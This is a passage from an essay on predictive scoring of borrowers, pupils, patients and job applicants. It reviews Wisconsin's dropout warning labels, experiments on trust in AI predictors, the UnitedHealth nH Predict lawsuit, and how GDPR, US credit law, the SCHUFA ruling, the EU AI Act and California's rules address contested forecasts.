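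Among 1,888 pupils close to the cutoff for a red label, the label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points. The sample was small, so the estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2 to 11.6 points. At the cutoff between green and yellow, the estimated rise was 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1. Liu and colleagues sum up the evidence as "weak or null effects on student success".

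If red labels had cut the graduation rate by 5 points, Perdomo and colleagues would have been very unlikely to get their estimate, but a loss of one or two points remains possible. The comparison also covers only pupils near the line, so the label might have affected a pupil with a score of 30 differently. It compares red labels with yellow ones, which were also warnings. The average effect could combine gains for pupils who got tutoring with losses for pupils whose school gave up on them.

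How schools used the labels matters even more. The state advised them to deal with pupils labelled red first but left them to decide what to do. "They just handed us the data and said, 'Figure it out,'" one superintendent told The Markup. A label can't help a pupil or hold her back if nobody acts on it, so Wisconsin is a poor test of what happens when a school follows its forecasts closely. Liu and colleagues mention a similar case, a large pilot study in which employment caseworkers mostly disregarded a program's advice on where to send jobseekers.

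Perdomo and colleagues also describe two randomised trials of other warning systems, which compared whole schools and so could detect effects on pupils far from any cut-off. In one, about half of 73 schools in three Midwestern states adopted a system. After a year, slightly fewer of their pupils were chronically absent, but suspensions and low grades had not changed. A trial in 41 schools over two years had similar results. Neither trial lasted long enough to show much about graduation.

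Schools might be able to avoid the risk of labelling pupils altogether. Perdomo and colleagues built one model from data about pupils and their surroundings, and another from data about schools and districts alone. Of the 11 percent of pupils rated most at risk, 61 percent graduated on time under the fuller model and 68 percent under the simpler one, so the simpler model also found pupils who needed help. A state could use the simpler model to direct money to struggling schools without giving teachers forecasts about individual children, though it would overlook struggling pupils in good schools. The Markup found that Wisconsin's department asked for 20 million dollars for struggling districts in 2011, but the governor cut the money and the department turned to DEWS. The department withdrew the scores on 12 October 2023 and said it was evaluating the future of its early warning systems.

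### People who know about the forecast

A forecast might also change a person's behaviour because that person knows it has been made. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested this in four online studies with 1,305 participants, using a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. Participants may take both of two boxes or only Box B. Box A holds one dollar, and Box B holds either three dollars or nothing. They learn that an AI system has already predicted their choice, and that Box B holds the three dollars if the system predicted they would take only that box and nothing if it predicted they would take both. Their choice cannot change the contents, so taking both boxes always pays one dollar more.

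In the first study, 41 of 100 participants still gave up the guaranteed dollar when an AI had filled the box, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel had filled it. In the second study, with 601 participants, 42 to 45 percent gave up the dollar with the AI and about 15 percent with a random device. The AI made no real predictions in any of the studies.

Naito and Shirado's explanation is that some people treat their own choice as evidence of what the AI has predicted. These people reason that if they take only Box B, the AI probably predicted that, and the box is full. By this logic, leaving the dollar pays only if the AI is right more than two thirds of the time, but participants put its accuracy at about 62 percent on average. Those who left the dollar didn't rate its accuracy clearly higher than those who took it did. Trust in the AI's accuracy therefore can't be the whole explanation.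 Willingness to take risks may also have played a part, since it was higher among people who left the dollar.

A third study used imaginary situations closer to ordinary life. In one, a company has finished interviewing a candidate and makes an offer only if it predicts that she won't interview elsewhere. A rival firm then invites her to an interview. The company's decision is already final, though she doesn't know what it is, so turning the rival down can't help her. Across three such stories, participants gave up the extra option in 26.7 percent of cases when an AI had made the prediction and in 10.6 percent when nobody had. The figure was 36.6 percent when a human expert had made the prediction, so the effect is not specific to AI.

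The fourth study comes closest to the self-fulfilling prophecy problem. Its 201 participants played five rounds and saw the result of each. For about half of them, the supposed AI always predicted that they would take only Box B, and for the rest it always predicted both boxes. The predictions never changed, yet their overall accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 percent.

Naito and Shirado call this pattern consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy, but the rise in accuracy may simply reflect ordinary learning from rewards, rather than any authority that participants saw in the AI. The rise came from the group for whom the AI always predicted "both boxes", so Box B was always empty. Anyone who took only Box B got nothing that round and had good reason to take both next time. In the other group, where Box B was always full, the predictions did not become noticeably more accurate. If participants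 were learning from rewards, the prophecy would still be fulfilling itself, as in the loan example, where the score changed what people could get and they responded.

The experiments show that belief in a predictor can change some people's choices when a few dollars are at stake and the rules are on the screen. Most borrowers and pupils don't know what a formula has predicted about them, or how a decision depends on it. Those who do know may have more to lose than a few dollars, and might think harder or seek advice. The experiments also used a sham AI, so they can't show how people would respond to a system that has often been right about them.

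### When the forecast sets the length of care

A lawsuit against the American health insurer UnitedHealth concerns a forecast that may have made itself come true almost directly. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth developed nH Predict, a program that estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. According to the law firm DLA Piper's summary of the complaint (2025), the program compares the patient with similar patients, and UnitedHealth used the estimate in place of doctors' judgement to decide what to cover.

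Ten patients or their families allege that UnitedHealth stopped paying for rehabilitation the patients still needed, the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* reports. They then had to pay for the care themselves or go without. An earlier investigation by the health news site STAT reported that managers wanted staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the length the program projected, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*.

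If this is true, the forecast could hardly turn out wrong. Suppose the program projects 17 days for a woman with a broken hip. Payment stops after 17 days, she can't afford to stay, and she goes home. Her record shows a stay of 17 days even if she needed 30, and anyone who later updates the program with it will be adding apparent evidence that patients like her need 17. Unlike the lender, the insurer would not have to influence her behaviour, because it would control what it was forecasting.

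So far these are allegations. A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth business that includes naviHealth, denied them in a statement quoted in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. According to the statement, the tool is a guide to the help a patient may need, and coverage decisions are based on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

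In February 2025, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota granted part of UnitedHealth's motion to dismiss (*Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025). According to Becker's *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*, the two surviving claims are breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. The judge reasoned that he could resolve them by reading the insurance documents, so the patients might win without proving that any forecast was inaccurate or made itself come true. The case could still produce evidence on those questions, because in March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*).

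In May, in its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the court gave the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask to sue on behalf of a class and set a trial-ready date of around 6 December 2027. In its *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September, the court allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer, gave the patients more time to name their experts, and told both sides to propose changes to the other deadlines.

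## What the law lacks and what the authors propose

### One borrower's attempts to contest her score

Suppose the applicant whom the lender refused because her score was 18 percent, above its cut-off of 15, contests the score. If she lives in Germany, she can invoke the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, which lets people see the data companies hold about them and demand that inaccuracies be corrected. The score counts as her personal data even if it is wrong, as Hildebrandt notes on Jotwell. But nothing has happened yet that could make the score inaccurate. She may get a missed payment that isn't hers removed, but if that lowers her score only to 16 percent, she still gets no loan.

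Correction is the main tool that privacy laws offer against predictions, according to Solove's survey, *Artificial Intelligence and Privacy* (2025). Article 22 of the GDPR adds a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affect a person. Solove finds "solely" far too narrow, because people and programs now make many decisions together. If a loan officer reads an applicant's score before refusing the loan, the lender can argue that Article 22 does not apply. Solove suggests covering decisions in which automation plays a material role.

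In the United States, she would turn to the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970, which regulates companies that assemble information about people and sell reports on them to lenders, insurers and employers. If a lender refuses her because of such a report, it must tell her so. She can dispute wrong or incomplete facts in her file, but not the score based on them. The act mentions forecasts only in an exemption, which lets a company withhold "risk scores or predictors" when she asks for her file. A separate provision lets her see her credit score and the main factors that lowered it.

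A defamation suit would fail for a similar reason. She would have to prove a false statement of fact, but the prediction that she will default is not a fact yet, and the factual claim that eighteen percent of borrowers like her default is probably true.

California's Consumer Privacy Act counts inferences as personal information when a company uses them to build a profile of someone's behaviour, aptitudes or "predispositions", so that person can ask to see them. But it doesn't distinguish a guess that someone is married from a guess that they will divorce, and offers the same right of correction for both. Matsumi and Solove write in the abstract of *The Prediction Society* that many laws "lack a temporal dimension".

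Discrimination law doesn't require people to prove that a score is wrong. US lenders may not discriminate by race, religion, sex, age and a few other listed traits. Matsumi and Solove object that a formula can sort people by foot size or reading habits, which are on no list. Reading habits are the better example, because men tend to have larger feet and a court might treat foot size as a stand-in for sex. Solove's survey adds eye colour. If a program linked one eye colour to poor job performance, people with it could lose job after job without learning why. A law against every such criterion would go too far, since any selection puts somebody at a disadvantage, and legislators listed race and sex because of long histories of exclusion. But a program can create a new disfavoured group long before legislators notice.

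Courts that see a problem with a score tend to ask for better procedures, as Wisconsin's Supreme Court did in *Loomis*. Solove quotes the legal scholar Alicia Solow-Niederman, who thinks such procedures create only an "appearance of legality".

### Making predictors prove their case

Matsumi and Solove would start by having legislators recognise predictions as a separate category. They praise a German provision of this kind, which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) quotes in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The provision applies when a company uses a "probability value" for someone's future behaviour to decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract with that person. The company must be able to show, by a scientifically recognised statistical method, that its data are relevant to the forecast, and it may not rely on addresses alone. The provision covers only contracts, so it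 would not protect a defendant awaiting sentence.

The German rule also contains the core of Matsumi and Solove's second proposal, a minimum scientific standard for predictions. Those who make or use a prediction would have to prove that it meets the standard, so the borrower would not have to prove it wrong. Nobody could use an untestable prediction for a decision with serious consequences. Wachter and Mittelstadt's right to reasonable inferences shifts the burden of proof in much the same way, though it also covers inferences about the present.

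A lender could test a two-year forecast on people who borrowed more than two years ago. An open-ended forecast that a man will someday commit a crime would not meet the principle. Bail scores are harder to classify because courts jail many of the people with the highest scores, so the evidence about them is indirect, like the comparison of strict and lenient judges in New York. The principle alone doesn't settle whether that evidence is good enough, so a regulator would have to decide.

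A company could also meet the standard and leave the individual as helpless as before. The bus driver, for example, couldn't learn from his employer's trial whether he would have crashed. And if the standard required only that scores match outcomes, the lender that assigned its scores by coin toss would pass. To catch that lender, a regulator would have to require a test of how the decision affects people, which costs far more. Wisconsin had been scoring its pupils for about a decade before researchers published such an evaluation.

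Matsumi and Solove want expert regulators to examine these systems, because they doubt that explanations to individuals would help much. In his survey, Solove explains that few people could follow a complex formula, and those who could would also need the data behind it. That data includes millions of other people's records, which the company can't release without violating their privacy. Most laws leave companies to assess the risks of their own systems, which Solove compares to asking a fox to assess the danger to the chickens. He also sees difficulties with outside review, which comes close to a licensing scheme if regulators do it before a system's launch and may be too late to prevent harm if they wait.

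Explanations still help the borrower. If she learns that a high credit card balance lowered her score the most, she can pay it down and apply again. A regulator's finding that the formula works for borrowers in general would not help her do this.

### Fairness when the numbers are right

A regulator with excellent statisticians might still approve a prediction that society ought to reject. Matsumi and Solove therefore add what they call a humanities approach, which judges predictions by their fairness as well as their accuracy. They draw a precedent from American life insurance. In 1881, Prudential cut benefits for Black policyholders by a third while charging them the same premiums. It cited mortality figures, and Black Americans did die younger on average. Massachusetts banned such discrimination in 1884, and Connecticut, Ohio, New York and other states followed within about ten years.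 Supporters of these laws could accept the figures and still make an early form of the fossilization objection, arguing that death rates from a time of slavery and poverty should not set insurance terms for the next generation.

The laws failed because they regulated the terms of a policy but did not oblige insurers to seek Black customers, so insurers told their agents to stop soliciting them. In 1896, Prudential's statistician Frederick Hoffman published *Race Traits and Tendencies of the American Negro*, in which he used extensive statistics to argue that Black Americans were a bad risk. Many people who had been offered worse terms now got no offer. A modern law could fail in the same way. If it stopped lenders from charging people more because of a forecast, lenders could stop advertising to those people, so the law would also have to cover marketing and refusals.

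Matsumi and Solove argue that some uses of predictions should be illegal, however accurate the predictions are. Their clearest example is punishing a person for a crime he has not committed. The United States already has a ban of this kind in health insurance. A 2008 law forbids insurers to set premiums based on genetic test results, even though some genes predict disease very well.

Hildebrandt's review lists two more proposals, a way to "escape" the consequences of predictions that nobody can verify and an expiry date for predictions. Both would help the student who failed half her courses while her father was ill. To escape the prediction, she might get a hearing to explain that year, or a trial term on the degree she wants. An expiry date would stop advisers from consulting the same score two years later. But a university that recalculates its scores every term could obey the rule and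 still give her almost the same score. The failed courses would still be in the data, so the data would have to expire too. American credit law already does roughly this by requiring credit bureaus to leave most negative items out of their reports after seven years.

Letting people opt out of predictions can also backfire. If borrowers can opt out of scoring, those with good scores have little reason to do so, and a lender may come to treat opting out as a bad sign.

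They also don't help much when every employer in town buys the same forecast. Matsumi and Solove therefore ask legislators to weigh the combined effect of predictions on society, which no single employer has much reason to consider.

Matsumi and Solove offer principles but do not draft a statute. Someone would still have to decide how accurate a forecast must be, when it expires and which agency makes the final decision, and most of the political fight would be about those details. Hildebrandt worried about enforcement. She thought the draft seemed to rely on self-restraint towards its end, and she wanted legislation that creates "countervailing powers".

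Solove has since gone further on his own, calling for an Algorithmic Accountability Act in a TeachPrivacy post. The act would put stricter controls on health insurers, credit bureaus and employers, let regulators step in before an algorithm hurts people, and make companies liable when it does. Liability would help some people more than others. A patient whose insurer stops paying too early can call doctors to testify about the care she needed, but a borrower refused a loan would have to prove that she would have repaid it, so she would still face the unfalsifiability problem in court.

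Solove's view that most uses of such predictions should stop is in tension with "The Prediction Society". In his TeachPrivacy essay on *Minority Report*, he calls predictions about human behaviour "irreparably problematic", but the article proposes scientific standards and expiry dates to repair them. These measures could still govern the few uses he would allow.

### European law in December 2026

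The SCHUFA case, *OQ v Land Hessen*, began when a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but treated the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

The CJEU rejected that defence in December 2023. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused consumers with an insufficient score almost every time. The CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, borrowers could not get an explanation of the score from either company. SCHUFA would not have to explain it because SCHUFA had made no decision, and the bank could not explain it because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

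Article 22 prohibits such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Those safeguards must include appropriate statistical methods, measures against errors and discrimination, and a right to human intervention and to contest the decision.

This meets part of the proposal for scientific standards and puts the burden on the bureau. It also answers some of Solove's complaint about "solely", because a loan officer's involvement no longer exempts a score from Article 22 if the officer merely follows it. The right to contest is a weaker escape than Matsumi and Solove want, since a borrower who gets a human reviewer still can't show that she will repay. Bureaus may also avoid the ruling if lenders give scores less weight. The case also cast doubt on the German provision that Matsumi and Solove admire.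 The referring court suspected that the provision breached EU law because it regulates the use of a score but not its production.

SCL's *CJEU rules that two data processing practices by credit information agencies are* (2023) also covers a companion judgment about records of people whom a court had released from their remaining debts. Germany's public register deleted these records after six months, but SCHUFA kept them for three years. The CJEU ruled that a credit bureau may not keep them longer than the register does, so that people can make a fresh start. This is the closest European law comes to the expiry proposal, although it limits how long a bureau can keep a record of a past event, not how long it can keep a forecast.

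The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has since February 2025 banned using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban applies however accurate the system is, as Matsumi and Solove would want. But the word "solely" weakens this law too. Police may still use AI to help assess a suspect whom objective facts already connect to a crime, and tools that combine profiling with other evidence remain legal as "high-risk" systems.

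Programs that score borrowers, job applicants and students, or that price life and health insurance, are also high-risk. Their makers will have to use relevant and representative data, test for accuracy and allow for human oversight. If a system keeps learning after launch, they must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs become the data for later forecasts. This duty addresses part of the fossilization and self-fulfilling prophecy problems, but it might not cover a lender that rebuilds its formula by hand every few years.

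Hildebrandt thought that the Act provided many of the solutions proposed in the draft. It does cover training data and testing, but it does not require forecasts to expire, and most makers will assess their own compliance, an arrangement Solove compares to a fox guarding the henhouse. The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

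### California's rules and the Eightfold suit

California's privacy agency has issued rules on automated decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and health care, and businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must notify people before using such a system and explain the result on request. They must also let people opt out, though in many cases they can instead offer an appeal to someone who can overturn the decision. The opt-out or appeal gives Californians a version of escape. *Artificial Intelligence and Privacy* describes California's privacy act as an exception among laws on risk assessment because it requires businesses to submit their assessments to a regulator, a step towards expert review.

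The rules leave out insurance and criminal justice, two of the five fields discussed in "The Prediction Society". They also do not apply when a manager understands the score, considers other information and has authority to change the outcome. The borrower may gain nothing from them, since the privacy act exempts much of the data that lenders hold under federal financial privacy law. The rules treat a forecast like any other output, so they do not carry out the first proposal.

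In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants are suing under older laws, claiming that Workday's screening software discriminates by race, age and disability. In June 2026, a federal judge let their claims under California's discrimination law proceed, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. She found that they had adequately alleged a connection to California, where Workday allegedly designs and runs the software. The suit depends on traits that the laws list, so even a victory would not help an applicant whom a program rejects for something unlisted, such as her reading habits.

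Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik are suing under the Fair Credit Reporting Act instead, in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI Inc*. They allege that Eightfold scores applicants from 0 to 5 on their "likelihood of success" and sells the scores to employers, who often discard low scorers before anyone has read their applications. They also claim that Eightfold uses social media profiles, location data and other material that applicants never submitted. They argue that these scores are consumer reports, which Eightfold must let applicants see and correct. Fortune (2026) compares this with a credit agency's duty to explain why someone's score fell.

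Eightfold denies scraping social media and says it uses data from candidates and its customers. The source matters because the plaintiffs cite 2024 guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which suggested that the FCRA could cover companies that score workers with data from outside sources. The bureau withdrew that guidance in 2025, so the plaintiffs have to rely mainly on the statute.

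Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) reports that the case was in federal court by April 2026. On 1 October, Mills (2026) still described it in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* as a test of whether the FCRA covers such scores. If the plaintiffs win, applicants could learn that a report exists and correct a wrong job title in it. They might not get the score, because the act has an exemption for "risk scores or predictors". Even if she saw her score, an applicant rated 2 out of 5 could not show that she would have succeeded in a job she did not get.
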